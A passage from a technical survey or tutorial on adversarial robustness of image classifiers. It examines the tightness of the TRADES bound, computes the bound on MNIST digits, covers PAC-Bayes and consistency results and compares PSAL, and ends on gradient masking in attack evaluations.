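Since the bound depends on the scale of the scores, a smaller bound need not mean a more robust classifier. In the line example, the score 4x + 0.6 is positive for inputs above −0.15. It misclassifies −0.1, so its natural error is 0.05. But an attacker can no longer flip the prediction at 0.1, so its robust error is also 0.05, half that of the classifier in the table. With hinge loss and the best λ (0.2), its bound is 0.14. The less robust classifier, with the score 10x, has a smaller bound of 0.101.

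### Theorem 3.2 and its quantifiers

The word "tightest" rests on Theorem 3.2. It assumes at least two possible inputs and a non-negative calibrated loss that approaches 0 for large positive margins, as all four losses in the table do. Let B stand for the boundary term. For every gap θ between 0 and 1 and every tolerance ξ > 0, there exist a distribution, a score function f and a value λ > 0 such that R_rob(f) − R\*_nat = θ and

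ψ(θ − B) ≤ R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ≤ ψ(θ − B) + ξ

The left inequality is the upper bound rearranged. The right one limits the excess loss to at most ξ above the smallest value the upper bound permits, leaving almost no slack.

Theorem 3.1 holds *for every* distribution, score function and λ. Theorem 3.2 claims only that, for a given gap θ, *there exist* a distribution, a score function and a λ for which the bound is nearly exact. Someone with a dataset and a trained network can still choose λ, but the distribution and score function are already fixed, so Theorem 3.2 doesn't guarantee that the bound is nearly exact in their case.

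This example of the construction uses θ = 0.3 and hinge loss. Every input has the label +1 with probability 0.65, and f gives every input the score −0.01, so it always predicts −1. Its natural error is 0.65, while the best possible is 0.35. No attack changes a constant prediction, so the robust error is also 0.65 and the gap is 0.3, as required. The average hinge loss is 0.65 × 1.01 + 0.35 × 0.99 = 1.003, and the lowest achievable is 0.7, so the natural term is 0.303. The product of any two scores is 0.0001, and dividing it by λ = 0.0001 gives 1, which makes the boundary term zero. The bound is therefore 0.303 for a true gap of 0.3. A score of −0.001, with λ reduced to match, gives a bound of 0.3003.

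This classifier has no decision boundary and therefore no boundary error. The same is true in Zhang and colleagues' general proof, where f is negative everywhere and λ is small enough to make the boundary term negligible. They adapted the construction from Bartlett and colleagues, who used it to show that ψ is the best possible function for ordinary classification, without an attacker. The proof therefore shows that the bound is nearly exact for classifiers that are wrong too often on unmodified inputs, but it doesn't cover classifiers that an attacker can fool.

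The boundary term can still be nearly tight when boundary error is present. If the Bayes classifier has scores of +1 and −1 on the stripes, then with hinge loss the natural term is 0 and the boundary term is 1 + 1/λ. At λ = 100 the bound is 1.01, and the robust error is 1. With the cubic score in the line example, the bound is even closer to the robust error. But in both examples, someone again chose the distribution and the score function to make the bound tight.

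Theorem 3.2 shows that, if the boundary term is kept, no smaller continuous function can replace ψ⁻¹ and still give a bound that holds for all distributions, score functions and values of λ. It doesn't show how close the bound is on a particular dataset. That has to be calculated, as Zhang and colleagues did for two MNIST digits.

### Where a smaller bound is possible

Assumptions about the data can make the bound smaller. Frank shows that if the labels are noiseless, meaning each input has only one possible label, the natural error is at most R_φ(f)/φ(0). For exponential loss with an excess of 0.01, this bound is 0.01, compared with 0.141 from ψ⁻¹. This also improves the TRADES bound, because its natural term only has to bound the natural error. Bartlett and colleagues prove intermediate results for distributions in which few inputs are almost equally likely to have either label. For hinge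 loss, the noiseless assumption doesn't improve the bound, since ψ⁻¹ is already linear with slope 1.

Robust error can also be bounded using different quantities. The ordinary adversarial training loss, the average of the worst-case φ(f(X′)·Y), is an upper bound on robust error when φ is at least 1 on every mistake. Zhang and colleagues argue that this bound might not be tight in complex problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) propose a third bound in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, for a method called friendly adversarial training. It adds the loss on the unmodified input to a loss on a perturbed input. If any permitted perturbations fool the network, the second loss is the lowest loss among those perturbations, plus a small margin ρ. Otherwise it is the highest loss within the radius.

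They call their bound tighter than the TRADES bound. But in their comparison, they treat the TRADES boundary term as the highest loss against the true label, when the term actually compares f(X′) with f(X). The table below gives the three bounds for the line example, with hinge loss, the best λ for TRADES and ρ = 0.01. The robust error is 0.1 in every column.

| Bound | f(x) = x | f(x) = 1.25x | f(x) = 10x |
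|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.1913 | 0.1888 | 0.1013 |
| Adversarial training loss | 0.2900 | 0.1125 | 0.2000 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 0.3710 | 0.1885 | 0.1010 |

Each of the three is the smallest in one column. For the score 1.25x, the ordinary adversarial training loss is far closer to the true value than the TRADES bound is. This is consistent with Theorem 3.2 because the theorem compares only bounds that share the TRADES boundary term.

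Frank instead compares the robust error of f with R\*_rob, the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve. The right-hand side is then the adversarial training loss minus its lowest possible value. If the two classes are more than 2ε apart, R\*_rob is 0 and the bound is that difference divided by φ(0). Dividing by φ(0) removes the need for φ(0) ≥ 1.

This baseline is more natural for robustness, but no convex loss can give such a bound for every distribution, and the hinge, exponential and logistic losses are all convex. Frank describes a counterexample in which both classes are equally likely and spread uniformly over the same ball of radius ε. Let f be 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. An attacker can move any input to the centre, so f fails on every positive input, and it gets the negative ones wrong without an attack. Its robust error is 1 for every n, although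 always answering "+1" would give 0.5. Yet as n grows, the adversarial training loss approaches its lowest possible value. A bound based on the excess loss alone would have to approach zero while the excess robust error stayed at 0.5.

The TRADES bound remains valid here because the boundary term counts every input that can reach the centre. With hinge loss, the bound allows a gap of slightly more than 1 between robust error and R\*_nat, while the true gap is 0.5. The factor of two comes from double counting, since half of the inputs near the boundary were already misclassified. Frank proves bounds against R\*_rob for convex losses under extra conditions on the distribution, and leaves open whether they are the best possible.

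## Compute the bound on real data

Zhang and colleagues computed both sides of their bound on one real task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s. The two sides differed by less than 0.007, a gap they call "very small". But the bound was still about twice the robust error, and the figure they computed for it is not guaranteed to be a valid upper bound.

### The experiment on two digits

The network had two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and a single output, the score f. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the MNIST 1s and 3s for 30 epochs, using the TRADES objective with hinge loss and ε = 0.1, a third of the usual MNIST radius. With hinge loss, the bound is the excess hinge loss plus the boundary term.

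They trained a second network in the ordinary way to estimate the lowest achievable natural error and hinge loss. The network made no errors and had a loss of 0.0, so they set both values to zero. They then used 20 steps of PGD to look for the worst point near each test image.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" reports the robust accuracy, the average hinge loss R_φ(f) and the difference Δ between the two sides of the bound for four values of λ, with a separately trained network for each. Adding Δ to the robust error gives the bound. At λ = 2, the robust error is 0.0057 and Δ is 0.006708, so the bound is about 0.0124.

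| λ | Robust accuracy | R_φ(f) | Δ | Bound | Bound ÷ robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.43% | 0.0006728 | 0.006708 | 0.0124 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 99.41% | 0.0004067 | 0.005914 | 0.0118 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 99.37% | 0.0003746 | 0.006757 | 0.0131 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 99.34% | 0.0003430 | 0.005860 | 0.0125 | 1.89 |

The standard MNIST test set has 1,135 ones and 1,010 threes. If Zhang and colleagues used all 2,145 images, the attack succeeded on 12 to 14 of them. Three of the four accuracies don't match any whole number of errors out of 2,145, so they may be averages over batches or runs.

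The boundary term makes up 95% to 97% of the bound in every row. In the last three rows, R_φ(f) is less than 1/2,145. Since each mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, those networks can't have misclassified any unmodified image, and all their robust error is boundary error. At λ = 3, the boundary error is 0.0059 and the boundary term is 0.0114. The doubling therefore comes almost entirely from replacing the count of flipped predictions with hinge loss. A flipped prediction can count for more than 1, and a safe image still adds to the loss if the product of its two scores is below λ.

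The difference of 0.006 is small because both sides are close to zero. It would be impressive for a robust error of 40%. If the factor of two also held on a harder task, a robust error of 30% would give a bound of 60%, and any robust error above 50% would give a bound above 100%, which is useless. But the theorem doesn't fix the ratio, which ranged from almost 1 to more than 100 in the line example. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary adversarial training loss is a looser bound, but they didn't report that loss for these four networks, so these results don't test the suggestion.

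### PGD underestimates both sides

PGD can miss the worst point, so the robust error and the boundary term in the table may both be too low, and the computed bound may fall below the true robust error.

If PGD missed adversarial examples for only 15 test images at λ = 2, the true robust error would be 0.0127, above the computed bound of 0.0124. On a ten-class MNIST network released by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, stronger attacks later lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points. Those attacks used a radius of 0.3, and PGD probably misses fewer adversarial examples at a radius of 0.1 with only two digits to classify.

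Hinge loss can also stall the attack, because it is flat wherever the margin exceeds 1. An attack that follows its gradient from such a point never moves, and it returns a loss of zero whether or not an adversarial example exists. The general version of PGD in Zhang and colleagues' appendix starts from the unmodified image and follows the gradient of the surrogate loss. With hinge loss, it would stall on most images here, since their average loss is nearly zero. Attacking the score itself avoids the problem.

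### Setting the optimal risks to zero

The ordinary network made no mistakes on 2,145 images, so its natural error is at most 0.21% with 99% confidence. The lowest achievable natural error, R\*_nat, can't be higher than the network's, so the same bound applies to it. Testing a trained network can therefore show that R\*_nat is small, but not that it is zero.

For hinge loss, assuming zero is nevertheless safe. The lowest achievable hinge loss is exactly twice R\*_nat, because an input whose likelier label has probability η costs at least 2(1 − η). Writing B for the boundary term, the theorem then becomes

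R_rob(f) ≤ R\*_nat + ( R_φ(f) − 2R\*_nat ) + B = R_φ(f) − R\*_nat + B

The right-hand side is largest when R\*_nat is zero. If the true value is higher, the computed bound is looser than necessary but still valid.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim restate the TRADES bound without the optimal risks, as the average surrogate loss plus the boundary term. This bound holds for any loss that is at least 1 on every mistake, and it needs no ψ-transform. With hinge loss and zero optimal risks, it gives the same number that Zhang and colleagues computed.

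### The sampling margin

The values in the table are averages over test images, so they also need a sampling margin. For n independent values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin is √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) at confidence 1 − δ. For 2,145 images and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.033, which is more than twice the largest bound in the table.

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for averages close to zero. A sharper limit uses the relative entropy between two error rates,

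kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

If the measured average is q, the upper limit is the largest p for which kl(q, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

Neither inequality applies directly to hinge loss, because it has no maximum. Both apply if the loss is capped at 1, and the capped loss still counts every mistake as 1. Capping can only lower the average loss, so the published averages can safely be used in place of the capped ones. The table gives the limits for λ = 2, each with 99% confidence.

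| Quantity | Measured | Hoeffding limit | Relative-entropy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural term | 0.0007 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| Boundary term | 0.0117 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0124 | 0.078 | 0.024 |
| Robust error | 0.0057 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

The limit on the sum holds with 98% confidence, because either part can fail. A bound of 2.4% would still be informative, but it assumes that PGD found the worst point for every image and that one network was chosen in advance. Someone who computes the bound for all four networks and reports the smallest must divide δ by four.

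### How to get a valid number

A calculation that avoids these problems would run as follows.

1. Fix the network, the loss and λ without looking at the test images.
2. For each test image, use a sound verifier, such as interval bound propagation, to find a lower limit on f(X′)·f(X) over all permitted X′. Divide it by λ and apply the loss, capped at 1. For a loss that never increases with the margin, the result can't be below the true maximum.
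3. Average the results, do the same for the capped loss on the unmodified images, and add a sampling margin to each average.
4. Add the two limits. Optimal risks are needed only for a bound on the difference from R\*_nat. In that case, zero is the safe value for the lowest surrogate loss.

Suppose an image has a score of 2, and λ = 2. The verifier proves that the score stays above 0.5 everywhere within the radius, and the lowest score PGD finds there is 1.2. Multiplying the image's score by the verifier's bound and dividing by λ gives 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.5, so the hinge loss is at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same calculation with PGD's score gives 2 × 1.2 / 2 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the hinge loss at that point is 0. The true loss therefore lies between 0 and 0.5.

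But the verifier has already proved that the score stays positive, so the image is certified. A direct count of uncertified images would add 0 for it, while the boundary term adds 0.5. In general, one minus certified accuracy is an upper bound on robust error that never exceeds the TRADES bound computed from the same verifier's limits. Anyone who can carry out step 2 can therefore get a bound at least as tight without the TRADES theorem. The theorem is more useful for designing a training loss than for measuring a trained network.

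### More than two classes

Yang and colleagues prove a bound for any number of classes. The bound is the natural error plus the probability that some permitted perturbation both changes the prediction and results in the network giving the true class a probability below one half.

With two classes, their bound equals the robust error. The second condition removes the double counting in the TRADES bound, because changing a wrong answer in a two-class problem makes it right. With three or more classes, an attacker can change one wrong answer into another, and the bound may count that image twice.

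The bound doesn't make robust error easier to compute, because it still requires knowing whether a permitted perturbation can change each prediction. For training, Yang and colleagues replace the counts with smooth terms and use PGD to find the perturbed point, so the resulting loss is not a value of their bound.

### Bounds from the training images

The sampling margins above require images that were not used in training. A generalisation bound instead uses the training images to put an upper limit on the error on new images, so it has to allow for the network having been fitted to the training images. Such bounds are often vacuous, meaning that they exceed 100% and give no information about the error. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives an example of a 100-unit network whose bound is vacuous even with a million training examples.

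The figures can be far worse for robust error. In *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) bounded the gap between robust error on the training images and on new ones. They computed this bound for VGG networks, a family of deep image classifiers.

| Dataset | Measured gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
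| CIFAR-10 | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

A gap between two error rates can't exceed 1, so all three bounds are vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski et al., 2024) identifies the dominant factor as a product, with one term per layer, that estimates the network's Lipschitz constant.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can do better by considering a random network. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution over the weights, the prior Q₀. Training produces another distribution, the posterior Q, and each prediction uses weights drawn from it. If L̂ is the average error on n images and L the average error on new ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ

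kl(L̂, L) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

KL(Q‖Q₀) measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. If L̂ is 20% on 15,000 images and δ = 0.01, the bound on L is 29% for a divergence of 300 and 51% for a divergence of 3,000.

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, applied this approach to weighted votes of decision trees that distinguish MNIST 1s from 7s, at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They trained and tested with PGD perturbations plus a little random noise. The error on one random perturbation per image was 2.1%, and the bound was 6.5%. The measured probability that at least one of 100 random perturbations fools the vote was 2.5%, and the bound was 14.3%. When the trees voted with graded scores instead of yes or no, the second bound rose to 138.9%.

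However, these are not bounds on robust error. Viallard and colleagues prove that both probabilities are at most the robust error, because an attacker may choose any perturbation within the radius. Robust error can therefore exceed a bound on either one. Their test perturbations also target the vote as it was before its final weights were learned. They show that robust error exceeds the first probability by at most a certain distance between the random and the worst-case perturbations, but Mustafa and colleagues point out that this distance is very hard to estimate.

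Mustafa and colleagues bound robust error itself, for randomly drawn networks with randomised smoothing. They count an image as an error unless the smoothed network classifies it correctly with a certificate at the required ℓ2 radius. The resulting loss is at least the true worst-case loss and at most 1 per image, so the PAC-Bayes inequality applies. They add allowances for occasional false certificates from smoothing and for using a sample of 300 networks. They report bounds below 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only slightly above the certified error on held-out images. Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 model took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

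The allowance for sampling networks differs between the two statements of their theorem. The main text divides a term by the number of training images, and the appendix divides it by the number of sampled networks. Only the second version follows from the standard inequality for independent draws. With 15,000 images, 300 networks and a measured error of 20%, the allowance raises the error to 21% under the first version and 28% under the second. The published curves depend on which version the code uses, which is worth checking before relying on them.

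A constant classifier has a robust error of 90% on CIFAR-10, so a bound of 95% would be no evidence of useful robustness, even though it is below 100%. When Mustafa and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 prior without data, their trained model did no better than random guessing. They obtained their reported bounds by learning the prior from 70% of the training images and computing the certificate on the remaining 30%.

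*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) extends PAC-Bayes certificates to models that predict numbers, and acknowledges that its bounds "may appear conservative". The paper describes them as the first rigorous PAC-Bayesian bounds for adversarial robustness, but Mustafa and colleagues published theirs in 2024.

### Attackers with an average budget

Distributionally robust certificates bound the average loss on every data distribution within a stated Wasserstein distance of the observed one. The most common form of this distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, so an attacker can leave most images unchanged and move a few a long way. For example, suppose the data are all copies of one image that lies 0.4 from the decision boundary. An attacker who can move each copy by at most 0.1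 never causes an error, but one who can move the copies by 0.1 on average can move a quarter of them by 0.4, which gives an error of 25%.

A valid bound against the average-budget attacker therefore also covers the usual attacker, but it may be much looser. The simplest such bound adds L·ε to the average loss, where L is the loss's Lipschitz constant. With L = 20 and ε = 0.1, it adds 2. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) says these bounds are often conservative and notes that the common gradient-based alternative is only an approximation for small ε, not a true upper bound.

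Chu instead starts from the largest increase in loss that a perturbation of size t can cause on any image in the dataset, plotted against t. The smallest concave function that is never below this curve gives the certificate. It needs no Lipschitz constant, but a single vulnerable image can determine the result. On the 1-against-3 task, PGD changed at least a dozen correct predictions within a radius of 0.1. With the zero-one loss and an average budget of 0.1, the certificate for those networks would therefore be 100%, even though the attack failed on more than 99% of the images.

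## Check whether training on the loss inherits the guarantee

Training replaces the bound in Theorem 3.1 with a related loss that is easier to compute. This loss could inherit two properties from the theorem. The first is that its value is an upper bound on robust error, and the second is that a network whose loss is close to the minimum also has a robust error close to the minimum. The first holds up to a constant factor if the inner maximum is computed exactly, but the second fails in general, even for linear classifiers.

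### From the theorem to the code

Five changes separate the theorem from the training loss.

| In Theorem 3.1 | In training | Still an upper bound on robust error? |
|---|---|---|
| ψ⁻¹ of the excess surrogate loss | The surrogate loss itself | Yes, if the loss is at least 1 on every mistake |
| φ( f(X′)·f(X)/λ ) | φ( f(X′)·f(X) )/λ | Yes for λ ≤ 1; otherwise only after multiplying the total by λ |
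| Two classes | Cross-entropy plus a multi-class penalty | Yes, after dividing by a constant |
| The exact worst perturbation | Ten steps of PGD (on CIFAR-10) | No |
| The whole distribution | The training images | Only for those images |

Zhang and colleagues dropped ψ⁻¹ to keep the code simple and relied on λ to approximate its effect. This changes nothing for hinge loss, because ψ⁻¹ is then the identity. But no fixed λ can reproduce the effect of ψ⁻¹ for logistic loss, because ψ⁻¹ multiplies an excess loss of 0.01 by about 12 and one of 0.0001 by about 118.

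Moving λ outside the loss changes which images add to the robustness term. Suppose the score is 1 at an image and its lowest value within the radius is 0.5, so no attack can succeed. With hinge loss and λ = 1/6, the robustness term in the theorem is max(1 − 0.5 × 6, 0) = 0. With λ outside, the term is 6 × max(1 − 0.5, 0) = 3.

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy, which is one of the two steps they call heuristics. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the robustness term as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities for the original and perturbed images, which is zero when the probabilities are the same.

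The KL divergence alone doesn't bound the boundary error. If an attacker lowers the probability of the correct class from 51% to 49% in a two-class problem, the prediction flips but the divergence is only 0.0008. The whole loss is still large because the cross-entropy on the original image is 0.67.

This holds generally. Let q be the probability of the correct class on the original image. If the prediction on the perturbed image is wrong, this probability is at most 1/2 there. When q is close to 1/2, the cross-entropy −ln q is close to 0.69, and when q is much higher, the divergence is large. With β = 6, the loss is therefore at least about 0.62 whenever the perturbed prediction is wrong. Merging all the wrong classes into one can only lower the divergence, so the same limit holds for any number of classes. If the inner maximum is exact, the average loss divided by 0.62 is an upper bound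 on robust error.

PGD breaks this bound because it can return too low a loss, and averaging over training images limits the bound to those images.

### What it means to inherit the guarantee

An upper bound doesn't ensure that minimising the loss minimises the robust error. That requires H-consistency, where H is the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all linear classifiers or all networks with a given architecture. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, define a loss L as H-consistent for robust error if, for every distribution and every sequence of classifiers f₁, f₂, … in H,

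R_L(fₙ) − R\*_L,H → 0 implies R_rob(fₙ) − R\*_rob,H → 0

Here R_L is the average loss, and the starred quantities are the lowest values that classifiers in H can achieve. Classification calibration doesn't imply this property, because calibration concerns natural error and doesn't restrict the classifier.

The toy problem with alternating stripes shows that a classifier with a lower TRADES loss can have a higher robust error. With hinge loss and λ = 100, the Bayes classifier with scores of ±1 has a TRADES loss of 1.01, while a classifier that always answers "+1" has a loss of at least 1.99 but half the robust error. With λ = 1, the constant classifier has the lower loss, at 1 compared with at least 1.75 for the Bayes classifier. A suitable λ makes the loss favor the more robust classifier here, but in other cases no λ does.

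### Linear classifiers that TRADES gets wrong

*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives two such cases. Both use linear classifiers w·x with unit weight vectors, logistic loss, and an ℓ2 attacker with radius 0.1.

In Theorem 4, the data consist of four points, and a classifier with zero robust error exists. The points (0, −0.109) and (0.994, −0.109) have label +1, while (0, 0.109) and (−0.994, 0.109) have label −1. A point is safe if its margin exceeds 0.1. The table compares two classifiers when all four points are equally likely and λ = 1, with the loss in base-2 units.

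| Weights | Margin of near points | Margin of far points | TRADES loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0.109 | 0.109 | 1.92 | 0% |
| (0.994, −0.109) | 0.012 | 1 | 1.47 | 50% |

The logistic loss keeps falling as a margin grows, so its large decrease on the far points outweighs its small increase on the near ones. The classifier with the lowest TRADES loss is close to the one in the second row and also has a robust error of 50%.

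The proof puts almost all the probability on the far points. As their share approaches 1, the minimiser approaches the second classifier for any given λ. When λ is inside the loss, the share required depends on λ. For example, with equal shares and λ = 0.0001, the minimiser has no robust error. The argument therefore gives a separate distribution for each λ, although the theorem states that a single distribution works for every λ. With λ outside the loss, as in the code, equal shares work for every λ.

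Theorem 4 also depends on fixing the length of the weights. If we multiply both sets of weights by 200, the robust classifier's loss falls to practically zero and the other's rises to about 30. The weights of a neural network normally have no fixed length, though weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has a similar effect.

In Theorem 5, the inputs cover the unit circle evenly. Those in the right half have the label +1, those in the lower-left quarter have −1, and those in the upper-left quarter have either label with equal probability. Because the inputs are evenly spread, the robustness term has the same value for every classifier in H. Changing λ therefore doesn't change the minimiser, whether λ is inside or outside the loss, and TRADES reduces to ordinary training with logistic loss.

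Minimising that loss points the weights in the direction of the average of label times input, which is along (3, 1), or 18.4° above the horizontal. The weights of the classifier with the lowest robust error point 5.7° above the horizontal.

| Direction of weights | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4° (lowest TRADES loss) | 17.6% | 20.8% |
| 5.7° (lowest robust error) | 14.1% | 17.3% |

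The TRADES solution is worse on both accuracy and robustness, so it doesn't trade robustness for accuracy. The problem comes from using logistic loss with such a small set of classifiers, and it would occur even without an attacker.

Neither example refutes Theorem 3.1. In the four-point example, the losses of 1.92 and 1.47 are valid upper bounds on robust errors of 0 and 0.5, but the lower loss goes with the higher robust error.

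### Other losses have the same problem

The same is true of losses other than TRADES. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues proved in 2021 that no continuous function of the margin is H-consistent for linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1. They constructed a distribution whose label noise leaves the most robust classifier unchanged but moves the minimiser of the loss far from it. Their result disproved a consistency claim that Bao, Scott and Sugiyama published in 2020.

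The result extends to the worst-case losses used in adversarial training. For these linear classifiers, an attacker can lower a margin m by at most ε, so the worst-case loss is again a continuous function of m. The same reasoning applies to TRADES, because the lowest value of f(X′)·f(X) is m² − ε|m|, which is also continuous in m.

In the same paper's simulations on two line segments, a robust error of zero was possible at a radius of 0.1, but minimising hinge loss gave 7.0% and minimising logistic loss gave 7.6%.

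Using a richer set of classifiers doesn't fix the problem with convex losses. The 2021 paper shows that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the worst-case versions of these losses fail a related pointwise condition called H-calibration. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, excess loss gives no non-trivial bound on excess robust error for these losses.

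If H contains every measurable function, some non-convex losses do succeed. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that a worst-case loss is consistent exactly when some score α satisfies

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0)

No convex loss can meet this condition, but the ρ-margin loss does. It is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ, and stays there, so at α = ρ the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1. When both labels are equally likely, its average is lower for scores well away from zero. A convex loss allows scores near zero, where a tiny change can flip the prediction.

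This test is inconclusive for TRADES, whose robustness term compares two scores instead of a score and a label. In the earlier counterexample, both classes fill the same small ball, and scores of ±1/n let an attacker flip every prediction. With hinge loss and λ = 1, that classifier has a TRADES loss close to 2, while a constant score of 1 has a loss of 1, so minimising TRADES does not select that classifier. With logistic loss and λ = 10, however, scores near zero give the lowest loss, and the counterexample applies again.

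### Conditions that restore the guarantee

Worst-case convex losses can still be consistent for particular distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, this happens exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, apart from differences that don't affect the error. For two one-dimensional normal distributions with the same spread and means 2 apart, this condition holds exactly when ε is below 1. For other distributions it can fail at every positive ε, and there is no known general way to check it in higher dimensions.

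Frank's 2025 bound against R\*_rob implies that it is also enough for the two classes to lie more than 2ε apart. For some distributions whose classes are closer, the same paper shows that the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess worst-case loss. This holds if one label remains clearly more likely than the other at every input, even after the best possible attack.

These results cover only adversarial training, but TRADES has its own guarantee when classifiers in H can bring its exact loss arbitrarily close to zero. The loss bounds robust error up to a constant, so as the loss goes to zero, the robust error must too. This is why lengthening the weights fixed the four-point example. The loss could also approach zero if the classes are separated and the network is flexible enough to give each class a confident score that stays constant within ε of its images.

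Awasthi, Mao and colleagues argue that real datasets allow zero robust error, because networks trained on the training and test images together can easily reach 100% accuracy under attack. But they tested attacks on a finite set of images, which doesn't prove that zero robust error is possible on the whole distribution.

Networks trained only on the training images have a loss far above zero on new ones, so we can conclude little about them from this guarantee. Under PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43% of test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Its exact TRADES loss on the test set must therefore be at least 0.62 × 0.43, or about 0.27.

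### Does a better-founded loss train better networks?

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues propose an alternative called PSAL (principled smooth adversarial loss). For two classes, it is

Φ( f(X)·Y ) + ν · ( the largest fall in f(X′)·Y within the radius )

Like TRADES, it adds a penalty for changes in the output to a loss on the unmodified image. In both linear counterexamples, a version using the ρ-margin loss finds the classifier with the lowest robust error.

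They compared PSAL with a well-tuned TRADES recipe on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, without extra data. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs for wide residual networks (WRN) of three sizes, under 40 steps of PGD and under the stronger AutoAttack.

| Network | Loss | Natural | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 84.33% | 55.92% | 55.19% |
| WRN-28-10 | PSAL | 86.07% | 57.12% | 55.66% |
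| WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 85.21% | 57.54% | 56.70% |
| WRN-34-20 | PSAL | 86.71% | 58.68% | 57.13% |
| WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 85.34% | 57.90% | 57.05% |
| WRN-70-16 | PSAL | 86.63% | 59.01% | 57.46% |

For the largest network, PSAL's advantage under AutoAttack is 0.41 percentage points, or 41 test images in 10,000. This is more than twice the standard deviation between runs, and the advantage appears at all three network sizes, so it is probably real. But it is small compared with the 1.86 points TRADES gains from moving from the smallest network to the largest. It is also less than half the 1.11-point advantage under PGD, a weaker attack. On CIFAR-100, the advantage falls from 2.72 points under PGD to 0.70 under AutoAttack. PSAL's gain in natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 is larger, at 1.3 to 1.7 points.

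H-consistency is a doubtful explanation for these gains, because the version that succeeds in the counterexamples uses the ρ-margin loss, while the CIFAR-10 networks used a logistic loss. For linear classifiers with weights of length 1, the PSAL penalty is constant, so the logistic version also reduces to ordinary logistic training. On the circle it gives the same classifier as TRADES, with a robust error of 20.8%.

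The guarantee for the logistic version is also weaker than H-consistency. It bounds the excess robust error by the PSAL loss minus the lowest value of a different loss, the worst-case ρ-margin loss. That difference needn't approach zero even when training minimises PSAL.

The settings also depart from the theory. For ten classes and ρ = 1, the derivation in the appendix requires ν to be at least 3, although the main text requires only 1. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with ν = 1, a squared penalty and, as in TRADES, PGD for the inner maximum.

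Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, extended the approach to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and again reported higher robust and natural accuracy than TRADES. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency, because the penalty differs too. Isolating it would require training otherwise identical networks with the ρ-margin and logistic versions of the same loss.

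## Attack the trained model

The measured robustness of a TRADES network depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network kept 56.61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and stronger attacks later lowered this to 52.92%. That overestimate was modest, but some other TRADES networks lost more than half of their apparent robustness when researchers attacked them properly.

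### How gradients mislead an attack

A defence masks its gradients if the local gradient doesn't point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). The loss around an image may be too flat or too rugged for a gradient attack.

Rounding can make the loss flat. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 200 and the wrong class a score of 0. The wrong class then has a probability of e^(−200), or about 10^(−87), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly zero, so PGD stays at its starting point. Multiplying a network's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without making the network more robust. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in networks trained on voting data to this kind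 of numerical instability.

On a rugged loss surface, the nonzero gradient leads the attack to a nearby peak, where it gets stuck. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence had a rugged loss surface, partly because it applied random processing to each image before classifying it. Switching off the randomness made the surface much smoother, though one obstacle to gradient descent remained.

Masking shows up when an attack that should be stronger does worse than a weaker one. Many steps of PGD should beat a single step. An attacker who knows the whole network should do at least as well as a black-box attacker, who sees only its outputs. Attacks should also succeed at least as often at a larger radius, because it permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a strong version of PGD did not become steadily more successful against one network as the radius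 ε grew.

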